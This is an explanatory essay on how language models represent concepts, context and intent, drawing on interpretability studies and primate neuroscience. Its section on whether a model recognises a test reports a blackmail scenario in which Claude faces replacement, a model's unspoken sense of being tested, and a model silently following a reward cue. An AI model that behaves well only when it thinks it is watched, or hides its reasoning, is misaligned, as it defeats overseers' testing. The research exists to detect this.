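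The two studies show that a network's architecture neither guarantees systematicity nor rules it out. Fodor and McLaughlin could still object that the systematicity came from the puzzles, when the architecture should have explained it. Few children get thousands of such puzzles. The test is also hard to run on a large language model, because its training text may already contain almost any short command. Researchers can also test whether the model can reuse a concept by changing that concept inside the model.

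### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) examines Claude models for directions in the residual stream that dispose a model to say a particular word, immediately or later. The method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, also produced the word readouts mentioned earlier.

A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here, each entry measures how much one number in the final layer changes when one number in an earlier layer changes slightly. The researchers averaged these tables over 1,000 texts:

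$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad v_k = J_\ell^{\top} u_k$$

The average covers every position $t$ and every position $t'$ at or after it. As before, $u_k$ is the output vector for word $k$. The result, $v_k$, is that word's direction in layer $\ell$. To read an activation $h$, one ranks all the words in the vocabulary by $v_k \cdot h$, leaving out a rescaling step.

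Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the output vector for "France" is (1, 0). The Jacobian gives "France" the direction (1, 1) in one text and (1, −1) in another, so the average is (1, 0). The first dimension favours "France" in both texts, so its effect remains, while the effects of the second cancel. Averaging therefore isolates a general tendency to output the word and removes effects that depend on a particular text.

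The J-space is the set of points that a few of these directions can add up to. About 25 of the directions are typically active at any position in the middle layers. Together they account for less than 10% of the variation in the activations, so most of what the network represents lies outside the J-space.

### One country, many questions

In a symbolic program, replacing France with China in a database query changes the answer whether the query is about capitals, languages or currencies. The researchers tried the equivalent on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how strongly the directions for "France" and "China" were present in an activation, then swapped the two strengths and left the rest of the activation unchanged. For example, if the directions were (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the activation (4, 1, 5) would become (1, 4, 5).

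The same edit changed the answers to four questions about France to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that one edit could not have changed all four answers if each type of question relied on its own stored version of the country.

The results were more mixed in a larger test, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each. The swap made the expected answer the model's top choice in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its J-lens direction, so the model may have been using another representation of it.

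Because "France" appears in these prompts, the edit resembles changing a word in the question. A harder case is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", where the model must infer "spider". Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the expected answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. It also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the direction for "spider" wasn't simply encoding the answer "8".

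The J-space matters more for these questions than its size suggests. In another experiment, the researchers averaged the activations for each unspoken concept across prompts that implied it, then split the resulting vector into a part inside the J-space and a part outside. The inside part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, or 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading back into the J-space.

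### What works without the J-space

A model can do some tasks with the same information without going through the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The results were similar for eight passages.

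Line lengths are a clearer example because the concept sometimes doesn't appear in the J-space. A model that continues a text with fixed line lengths has to keep track of how many characters fit on a line. While Sonnet 4.5 did this, the J-lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

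To see what depends on the J-space, the researchers removed its ten strongest directions at each position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as the one about the spider, fell to near zero when the range of layers was widest. Summaries, translations and sonnets became worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because it could then read the intermediate results in its own text.

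The researchers call the tasks that still work without the J-space automatic and the others flexible, but they can't predict which group a new task will fall into. Multiple-choice questions can require a good deal of knowledge, and language models are trained extensively on translation. If "automatic" just means "works without the J-space", the label doesn't explain why those tasks still work.

### How symbol-like is the J-space?

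We would expect a symbol to be reused across many questions and to be discrete. The researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' input vectors. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country's pattern to the other's as the mixture changed. From a little over a third of the way through the model, it usually stayed close to one country's pattern and then switched abruptly to the other's. This result doesn't depend on the J-lens, because the researchers measured the whole activation.

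A program that stores a list of words as symbols holds exactly the words it has read. The J-space seems to record the list's topic instead, and the model can use attention to look back at the items. After the single word "shark", the readout included "whale", "fish" and "ocean". When a list's 80 words all came from one category, nearly all of them appeared in the readout after the model had read only a few. With unrelated words, the readout held only about six of those already read at any time.

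The J-space differs most from a symbol system in its structure. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" can all be active without the readout showing how they are related. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* acknowledges that the model may organise these concepts in ways the lens can't detect. Dawlah and colleagues' finding that the workspace did poorly on who treated whom also suggests that it lacks relational structure. In Fodor and Pylyshyn's terms, the study found something like atomic symbols, but no expressions built from them.

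The method is also limited to directions for single entries in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection", a hidden instruction in a text, shows up as two separate words. Because the method starts from words, it can only find concepts that have them, which may make the J-space look more like language than it is. Some readouts make no sense to the researchers, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lens shows almost nothing. The researchers don't know whether the early layers contain no such concepts or whether the averaged Jacobian is too crude to find them.

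The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which many specialised systems in the brain share a small common channel. The comparison with a transformer is only partial, because the brain is thought to sustain this channel through signals that loop back, while information in a transformer passes through each layer only once per word. The researchers also didn't show that the rest of the model consists of separate specialised systems. The swap experiments don't depend on the theory.

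### Symbols and patterns compared

| | Symbols | Activation patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Exactness | A rule gives the right result in every case it covers | Often approximate: the best version of the concept swap worked in 101 of 192 trials |
| Graded similarity | Someone has to add it | Comes with the code: "shark" also brings up "whale" |
| Learning from data | Programs can infer new rules, but usually from predicates that a person chose | Training finds the features as well as the rules |
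| Reuse in new combinations | The notation allows it from the start | Depends on training: about 1% or more than 99% on SCAN's "jump" test |
| Ease of inspection | A person can read the expression | Takes probes, lenses and interventions, which can miss roles |

Two of these contrasts are weaker than they look. Fodor and Pylyshyn pointed out that a symbolic system can behave in a graded way if continuous quantities determine which of its rules apply. They also noted that such a system has to store its expressions explicitly, but not the rules that work on them. A person could therefore read every expression and still not know why one led to the next.

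An exact rule can also apply where it gives the wrong result. If Anna gives Ben a push, the earlier rule that whoever is given something then has it implies that Ben now has a push. A programmer has to anticipate such exceptions, whereas a network can learn them from examples, though it may apply them too widely.

### Do networks need symbols?

The **eliminative** position is that networks can replace symbols in explanations of thought. Rumelhart and McClelland came close to this position in 1986. They accepted that a network could implement a symbol-processing machine, but denied that such abilities were central to human thinking. Evidence from language models partly supports their view, because Claude can write fluent Spanish without using the J-space's direction for "Spanish". However, the model uses that direction when it has to name the language or reason about it, and the GPT-OSS experiments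 found structured bindings in the kinds of task that symbols handle well.

Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to accept networks on the **implementational** view, in which symbols explain thought and networks explain how the brain runs them. David Touretzky built such networks to reproduce the data structures of the programming language LISP. If large language models worked this way, a concept swap should succeed whenever the model could answer the original question, but swaps often fail even then. These failures are weak evidence against this idea, because the J-lens direction may not have captured the model's real representation.

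Smolensky, van Gelder and Chalmers held that networks can have structured representations without implementing a conventional symbol system. McCoy and colleagues' conclusion that networks approximate symbolic structures fits this view best, and it also explains why a model can be systematic in most cases and still fail in some. But calling a network "approximately symbolic" rules out very little unless someone specifies how good the approximation has to be and on which tasks.

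The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued since the 1990s for **hybrid** systems, which combine neural networks with symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn themselves suggested that networks might handle statistical inference while symbols handle other kinds of thinking. A language model that writes and runs a computer program is a hybrid, because the program carries out the steps that need to be exact. The J-space results suggest a looser division of labour within a single network, where a small set of reusable concepts serves some tasks and the rest of the activations serve others. But both parts consist of activation patterns, and nobody has shown that the reusable part follows symbolic rules.

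## How context is represented and how it changes other concepts

In a symbolic program, a token such as "key" means the same thing wherever it occurs. If its meaning should depend on the situation, a programmer has to write the situation down as well. In 1993, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed a notation for this, ist(c, p), which means that the statement p is true in context c. Suppose Anna is an actor:

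- ist(play, owns(Anna, castle))
- ist(life, rents(Anna, flat))

The two statements don't contradict each other, because each belongs to its own context. The program also needs rules for what carries over from one context to another. If Anna is tall in real life, she is also tall in the play, but her death in the play doesn't mean that she has really died. McCarthy thought that no one could describe a context completely, and that there is always a wider context outside it. His notation lets a program reason about contexts once someone has supplied them.

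In 1977, AI researcher Roger Schank and psychologist Robert Abelson proposed that people understand everyday events using scripts, which list the roles, objects and usual order of events in a familiar situation. A program with a restaurant script can read that Ben ordered soup, paid and left, and infer that he ate the soup. It needs another version of the script for restaurants where people pay first, and something more to handle unexpected events such as a fire alarm.

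Listing contexts in advance soon becomes impractical. If 20 yes-or-no facts about a situation can each affect what a sentence means, there are more than a million possible situations. Most of these need no rule of their own, but the programmer has to know which ones do. The program must also recognise which script applies. If Anna hands Ben a key, they could be at a hotel desk, completing a house sale or playing a game.

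### How attention builds context into a word's vector

A transformer has no list of contexts. It computes a new vector for each word from the words around it, mainly through attention. Each attention component, or head, multiplies the vector $h$ at every position by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. (This kind of key has nothing to do with the word "key" in the example below.) The head then compares the query at position $i$ with the keys at that position and all earlier ones:

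$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}, \qquad h_i^{\text{new}} = h_i + \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. The weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to 1, so the head adds a weighted average of the values to the word's vector.

This invented example uses a space with two dimensions, one for locks and one for music. The word "key" starts at (1, 1), "door" at (2, 0) and "piano" at (0, 2). The three matrices leave every vector unchanged, which keeps the arithmetic short. In "door key", the query for "key" has a dot product of 2 with both "door" and "key", so each word gets a weight of ½.

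| Text | Added to "key" | New vector for "key" |
|---|---|---|
| door key | ½(2, 0) + ½(1, 1) = (1.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 1.5) |
| piano key | ½(0, 2) + ½(1, 1) = (0.5, 1.5) | (1.5, 2.5) |

The vector for "key" has moved towards locks in one text and towards music in the other. The MLP can then use this shift to separate the two meanings clearly. A unit with weights (1, −1), which replaces negative results with zero, outputs 1 for the first vector and 0 for the second.

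If both "door" and "piano" come before "key", all three words get a weight of ⅓ and "key" ends up at (2, 2), as ambiguous as it was at the start. A real model has many heads with different matrices, and some can use grammar or position to pick out the right neighbour. Because attention doesn't reach later words, the model can't settle the meaning of "key" in "the key to the door" until it processes a later word.

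The same neighbour affects some words more than others. If "violin", at (0, 2), comes after "door", its query has a dot product of 0 with "door" and 4 with "violin" itself, so "door" gets a weight of only 0.06. "Door" then adds 0.11 to the locks dimension of "violin", compared with the 1 it adds for "key".

### The same context moves each word differently

In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma measured such movements in 23 base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as chatbots. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and into five prompts that framed the word in a particular way. One asked for the feelings it evokes, another for a typical situation involving it. The displacement of word $w$ under frame $\tau$ is

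$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0)$$

where $r$ is the activation at the word and $\tau_0$ is the neutral prompt. If a frame simply added one fixed vector, every word would have the same displacement.

A frame moves words partly in a common direction, but a large part of each displacement is specific to the word. In every model and at all three depths that Hu and colleagues examined, the main direction of variation explained only 7.3–14.6% of the differences between displacements. The standard method for finding such directions first subtracts the average displacement, so this figure leaves out whatever all the words share. A second measure, which keeps that part, implies that the displacements typically lay 38° to 50° from their average direction, whereas random ones would lie about 90° away. At 45°, half of a vector's squared length runs along the average and half across it.

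Some of the shared effect could come from grammar, because the word follows a colon in the neutral prompt but follows a word such as "of" or "by" in the others.

The part of the displacement that is individual to each word is related to the word's meaning to some extent. The displacements of abstract words deviated more from the average direction than those of concrete words, with correlations between concreteness and deviation of −0.21 to −0.41 in the four models tested for this. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. Both patterns are consistent, but they leave most of the variation between words unexplained.

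The pattern also carries over between models. To predict how "truth" would move in Llama, Hu and colleagues found other words that moved like "truth" in Qwen, then averaged those words' movements in Llama, giving the closest matches more weight. The predictions were well above chance in all three models they tried, even after they subtracted the average displacement. Shuffling these weights made the predictions useless. A context can therefore move the same groups of words in similar ways in two models, which is a more specific similarity than both models placing similar words near each other.

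These results are evidence against the view that a concept is one fixed vector. A vector for "truth" computed from many sentences is an average over contexts, and it may not exactly match the vector for "truth" in any one of them. Steering has a similar weakness because it adds the same vector everywhere, whereas a real change of context shifts each word's vector differently. Hu and colleagues call single-vector steering a useful approximation that throws away meaningful structure.

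The results are less of a problem for the linear representation hypothesis, under which a word's vector is a sum of many directions. Asking about feelings might add a direction for pain to "hammer" and one for joy to "wedding". The two words would then move differently even though both directions stayed fixed. Context would change the mixture of concepts, and measurements of whole activations can't distinguish a new mixture from a change in the concepts themselves.

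### A context that monkeys had to infer

The prompts in that study state their context explicitly, but in many situations the context has to be inferred. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, studied how the brain represents an inferred context.

Two monkeys saw one of four images at a time and had to either release a button or keep holding it. The correct response earned a drink for two images, but only avoided a delay and a repeat of the trial for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four images changed at once, without a signal. The two sets of rules are the two contexts. No image, action or reward belongs to just one context, so trials from the same context share only the fact that they tend to occur together.

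After a switch, a monkey usually got the first image wrong. It then did better than chance on images whose new rules it had not yet experienced. The monkeys had evidently learned that the rules change together, rather than relearning each image separately.

While the monkeys worked, the researchers recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and in two areas of the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and decisions. An ordinary decoder, the neuroscientist's version of a probe, could read the context from all three. But a decoder can succeed even if the brain has no general code for context. Compare two invented codes:

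| Condition | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Context 1, reward | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Context 1, no reward | (1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Context 2, reward | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Context 2, no reward | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

A linear decoder trained on all four conditions reads the context perfectly from either code. If the decoder is trained only on the two conditions with a reward, it learns the direction (1, 0) for code A. This direction also gives the right answer for the two conditions without a reward. For code B, it learns (1, 0, −1, 0), which gives zero for both conditions without a reward, because code B records each condition separately and doesn't indicate that the first two share a context.

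Bernardi and colleagues called a variable abstract if a decoder trained on some conditions worked on the others. This test is much stricter than ordinary decoding. Four images and two contexts make eight conditions, which can be split into two groups of four in 35 ways. Most of these splits were decodable, including ones that meant nothing in the task, but only a few passed the stricter test. Context passed it in all three areas just before an image appeared.

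The code then became more like code B within a fraction of a second. After the image appeared, an ordinary decoder could still read the context from one of the prefrontal areas with about 90% accuracy, but the stricter test was at chance.

The researchers also compared trials the monkeys got right with those they got wrong. The table shows how much the accuracy of each kind of decoding fell on the wrong trials, as a fraction of trials, with the standard deviation.

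| Area | Stricter test | Ordinary decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.107 ± 0.038 | 0.069 ± 0.108 |
| Dorsolateral prefrontal cortex | 0.069 ± 0.030 | 0.063 ± 0.090 |
| Anterior cingulate cortex | 0.065 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.098 |

The table shows that the abstract code weakens when monkeys make mistakes, but not that it matters more than ordinary information about context. Only the drops in the first column are statistically significant, which suggests that the monkeys' choices depended on the abstract form of the code. But in the two prefrontal areas, the drops in the two columns are nearly the same size. The ordinary measurements are also about three times as noisy, so a real drop in them could easily fail to reach significance.

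Some causal evidence comes from mice. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Mishchanchuk, Gregoriou and colleagues (2024) gave mice two levers. One delivered a reward 70% of the time and the other 10%, and the researchers swapped these odds without warning. Neurons in the ventral hippocampus encoded the hidden context in a way that passed a similar test. When the researchers destroyed neurons there, the mice relied less on inferring the context and more on tracking each lever's recent rewards. Destroying neurons removes everything they do, so this result shows that the region matters but can't isolate the role of its code for context.

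An abstract code can take time to develop. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded macaques from their first session on a task where a colour determined what the next shape meant. A square led to a reward after blue but not after green, and a diamond did the reverse. At first, colour, shape and their combination could all be read from activity in the prefrontal cortex. As the animals learned, the colour and shape signals faded, while the signal for their combination, which predicts the reward, remained. When the researchers introduced new stimuli that followed the same rule, the old and new stimuli came to share a code.

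Artificial networks can develop this kind of code too. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to say whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. All 35 ways of splitting the digits into two groups of four could be decoded from the network's last hidden layer, but only the two splits it had learned to report passed the stricter test. Testing a language model probe on unseen phrasings, as Kwon did, follows the same logic.

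### When the prompt gives words a new arrangement

The monkeys needed long training to learn the two contexts, but a language model can pick up a new structure from a single prompt, without any change to its weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (a different Park from the one behind the causal inner product), placed unrelated words such as "apple", "car" and "bird" on a 4 × 4 grid. They generated a list by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one, then had Llama-3.1-8B continue the list without mentioning the grid.

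To track what happened inside, they averaged each word's activations over its recent occurrences and calculated the Dirichlet energy, the sum of the squared distances between neighbours on the grid:

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Suppose apple, car and bird form a line in that order. If their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2, counting each pair once. If they lie at 0, 2 and 1, it is 4 + 1 = 5. Low energy therefore means that neighbours in the prompt are also neighbours in activation space, unless all the words have collapsed onto one point. Park and colleagues checked that they hadn't.

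As the list got longer, the energy fell and the averages spread out into a recognisable grid. Soon after the energy reached its minimum, the model rapidly got better at naming a valid next word. Copying neighbours seen earlier in the list could not explain how its accuracy rose. In a similar test with a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides of the ring, as the prompt required.

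Old meanings can also remain alongside new ones. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main dimensions of the activations still showed the usual weekly circle, and the scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth dimensions. But with enough examples, the model followed the scrambled order, so the largest pattern in the activations did not determine its answers.

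A model may form a grid in its activations without working out the grid's overall shape. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour of the current one, and attention can copy part of its vector into the current word's. Suppose four words A, B, C and D lie on a ring and have vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another. If half of each neighbour's vector is added to every word's own, A becomes (1, ½, 0, ½), B becomes (½, 1, ½, 0) and C becomes (0, ½, 1, ½). The dot product of A with its neighbour B is now 1, and with C, on the opposite side, it is ½, so simple mixing has produced the ring.

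*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three Gemma 3 models and OLMo-2-13B could do anything else with the new arrangement. The models reliably continued a walk that was already part of their own reply. When the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in their reply, they often failed, although the grid was just as clear in their activations.

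In a harder test, the prompt continued with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two squares below it, and the model had to apply the rule to a new word. The best accuracy was around 40%, on the smaller grid. When Lepori and colleagues listed the coordinates of every word instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule itself was not the main obstacle. They call the learned arrangement largely inert, meaning that it is present in the activations but unavailable for new tasks. The arrangement was also less clear in the activations for words in the examples than for the same words in the walk. One would expect this if the arrangement came from mixing each word's representation with that of the previous word, since in the examples the previous word is no longer a neighbour on the grid.

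GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before they answer, did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Newer models have overtaken both.

Other information from the prompt is easy for a model to use. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (Zhou, 2026) found that when a question concerns one fact in a list, the activation is roughly the sum of a part specific to the list and an "address" for the fact's place in it. It also found that changing the address can make the model answer with another fact.

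### Turning activations into text and back

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which context to look for, but someone examining a deployed model may not know what it has inferred about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that does not need a list of candidate contexts.

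A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the vector. If $z$ is the text that the verbaliser writes for activation $h$, training minimises

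$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

where AR is the reconstructor. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by trial and error: it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to people, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both on summaries of ordinary text, after which the reconstructor could recover 30–40% of the variation in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the figure only slightly, so there was little sign of a private code.

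An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. When it answered one message in Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before vodka came up in the user's message. The model seemed to have inferred from faint cues that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

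The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't include. Statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were also more likely to be right. The researchers could check these statements against the text, but that check doesn't work for statements about what the model has inferred.

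### Does the model recognise a test?

Whether a conversation is real or part of a test is a hidden context, much like the monkeys' two sets of rules. This context matters for safety because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would seem safer in testing than it is in real conversations.

In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and did not mention a test in its written reasoning, but the verbaliser's text for its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

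To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions from 50 random positions in each of the model's transcripts and had another model flag the transcript if any of them referred to a test. Even if only 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of one another, this rule would flag about 40% of ordinary transcripts. In practice, it flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, and both were about designing tests.

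The researchers then checked the readings in three ways:

- **Tests against real use.** The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned being tested.
- **Steering.** They computed a direction from the difference between a prompt that announced a test and a similar one that didn't. Adding it increased the readings in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it reduced them.
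- **More realistic prompts.** They rewrote the questions in 11 evaluations to look like messages from real users. A chemistry problem, for instance, became a request for help with a lab result. The readings fell or stayed the same in all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

The readings are better for comparing situations than for estimating how sure a model is. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% chance to being tested. In the blackmail evaluation, the method found fewer cases than were evident in the model's written reasoning, because it sampled only 50 positions from a reply thousands of words long.

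The three checks also share a weakness. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it could infer from an activation about a chemistry exam that the text comes from a benchmark, even if the original model had not. More realistic prompts would also reduce such guesses. Steering doesn't fully rule this out, because the verbaliser may just be describing the direction that the researchers added. In three evaluations, though, steering away from the idea of a test also made the model itself mention tests less often, which the verbaliser can't have caused.

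A separate experiment tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. The prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, but a user then asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. The original behaviour was fragile and did not reappear in the public version. An equivalent test for recognising evaluations would edit only the part of a description about being evaluated, then check whether the model handled the task differently rather than just talking about tests less.

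## How intent is represented

A model that reads "Anna hands Ben the key so that he can open the door" has to work out what Anna is trying to achieve. If the model then writes the rest of the story, its activations may already represent part of the ending and influence the sentences that lead there, which would be something like an aim of its own. Evidence that a model represents a character's intent is not evidence that it has such an aim, or vice versa, because a network could represent Anna's intent without intending anything itself.

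### Intention as commitment

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three senses of "intention." Anna can intend to give Ben the key tomorrow. She can hand it over with the further intention that he open the door. She can also hand it over intentionally, rather than dropping it into his bag by accident.

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1987) based his theory on intentions for the future, which he treated as parts of larger, incomplete plans. Anna can rationally want Ben to have the key and also want to keep it. But once she intends to give it to him, she has to find a way to meet him. She can't also intend to lend it to Clara that afternoon, and if Ben doesn't turn up, she will try again. Bratman (2016) describes the norms behind this: plans should be consistent, include the means to their ends and remain stable over time. Intentions can also concern the present. *Two Faces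 of Intention* distinguishes intending to start a car later today from intending to start it now.

In 1990, Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, turned these ideas into a logic for artificial agents. Its central notion is the persistent goal. An agent $x$ has the persistent goal $p$ if

$$\text{GOAL}(x, \text{LATER}\,p)\;\wedge\;\text{BEL}(x,\neg p)\;\wedge\;\text{BEFORE}\big(\text{BEL}(x,p)\vee\text{BEL}(x,\Box\neg p),\;\neg\text{GOAL}(x,\text{LATER}\,p)\big)$$

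The first part means that $x$ has chosen a future in which $p$ comes true, and the second that $x$ believes $p$ is false now. The third part is the commitment that $x$ won't give up the goal before coming to believe either that $p$ is true or that it never will be. A second version adds a reason $q$ and also lets $x$ drop the goal on learning that $q$ is false. If Anna's reason is that Ben needs to get in, she can keep her key once she hears that the door is unlocked.

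Anna is committed to what she intends but not to what she only expects. Suppose she expects to be locked out until evening because Ben will have the key. If she finds a spare, she stops choosing a future where she is locked out, even though that future is still possible. Being locked out was therefore never a persistent goal.

In this logic, a person intends an action if they have the persistent goal of doing it while believing, just beforehand, that they are about to do it. If Anna intends to give Ben the key, but it drops out of her bag and he picks it up, he has the key, but she has not done what she intended.

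Someone who builds an agent this way programs in its goals and the rules for abandoning them. Nobody writes these into a trained network, so researchers look for activations that serve the same function.

### What a sender wants from a reply

The probe in Kwon's experiment classified whether people who shared their work wanted recognition or criticism. It scored 1.00 in the small Qwen model and in five others, including Llama, Mistral and Phi models. It scored 0.99 in two base models, which have no training as chatbots, so the representation doesn't depend on training a model to be helpful.

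The probe may have reached these scores by detecting requests instead of intent, because senders who wanted criticism asked for it ("be blunt"), while those who wanted recognition mostly didn't ask for anything. Kwon therefore wrote another set in which both kinds of sender make a request, such as "please just celebrate this with me". The probe still scored 0.90–1.00 in the four models tested. The score based on word counts rose from 0.48 to 0.69, because people use different words to ask for praise and for criticism.

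In a harder set, the sender never states a preference. The object is either a birthday present for the sender's mother, which suggests the sender wants appreciation, or meant for a portfolio, which suggests the sender wants scrutiny. The probe scored 0.87–0.95 across the six models, compared with 0.65 for word counts.

Birthday presents are also a warmer subject than portfolios, so the probe could have been detecting warmth instead of intent. To separate the two, Kwon wrote messages for all four combinations of warmth and intent, trained the probe on the warm messages and tested it on the neutral ones. It scored 0.83 in Qwen but only 0.63 in Llama, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Warmth can't be the whole explanation, but the probe may rely on it a good deal in Llama.

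### Acting on the sender's intent

Kwon then checked whether the models' replies respected a wish for recognition. The table shows how often the replies to 60 messages left out unrequested feedback, with and without steering.

| Model | Normal reply | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
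| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The scores came from an automatic word list. Three people, including Kwon, also judged 60 replies from the smallest model without knowing which ones came from steering, and their judgments largely matched those scores.

Only the first three models have a clear gap between representing the intent and acting on it. In the others, the normal and steered results are too close to distinguish. The gap therefore isn't a general property of language models, and it may reflect how readily each model offers feedback. Plain instructions also work, and the smallest model held back feedback 93% of the time when Kwon told it what the sender wanted. But a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered the rate from 65% to 45%.

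Steering the smallest model with the difference of averages failed and tended to produce more unwanted feedback. Kwon thinks the averages mix the sender's intent with the model's habit of offering feedback. The direction that worked came from a different method and a different layer, so it is unclear which change mattered.

It is also unclear what the successful direction represents. When Kwon added it to messages that explicitly asked for criticism, the share of replies with feedback fell from 77% to 7% in one Qwen model and from 80% to 12% in the other. The direction could mean "don't give feedback", or it could make the model treat the sender as someone who wants recognition. Kwon favours the second explanation, because the direction is nearly at right angles to one that separates replies with feedback from replies without it. This is weak evidence, because most pairs of directions in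 a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles.

A comparison with random directions is only slightly more convincing. In the smallest model, steering towards criticism instead of recognition changed the number of replies with feedback by 14 out of 24, while the most effective of 48 random directions of the same length changed it by 13. The evidence that models represent what the sender wants is considerably stronger than the evidence that this direction controls how they act on it.

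The range of intents is also narrow. Kwon tried two other contrasts. The first compared senders who wanted to vent with senders who wanted to solve a problem. The results were similar, but word counts alone scored 0.79. The second compared senders who wanted support with senders who wanted help, when neither said which they wanted. The probe scored 0.71–0.86, against 0.57 for word counts, but steering worked no better than steering in random directions. All these contrasts concern the kind of reply someone hopes for, and none involves an intent to deceive or persuade, or the purpose of a character such as Anna.

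### From the speaker's intent to the model's output

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer properties of the text's likely writer, including their goals, and that its representations of these properties then influence what it writes, as a person's intentions influence their language. If a letter begins with flattery because its writer wants a loan, a model that has inferred this will continue with a request for money. Kwon's results for models without chatbot training fit the first part of this argument, that models can infer such properties.

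The inferred goal is still the letter writer's. It partly shapes the text as an intention would, but the model could continue an angry refusal from the bank just as well. Showing that the model plans its own output requires other evidence, and the clearest comes from poems, where the end of a line is harder to write than the beginning.

### Planning a rhyme

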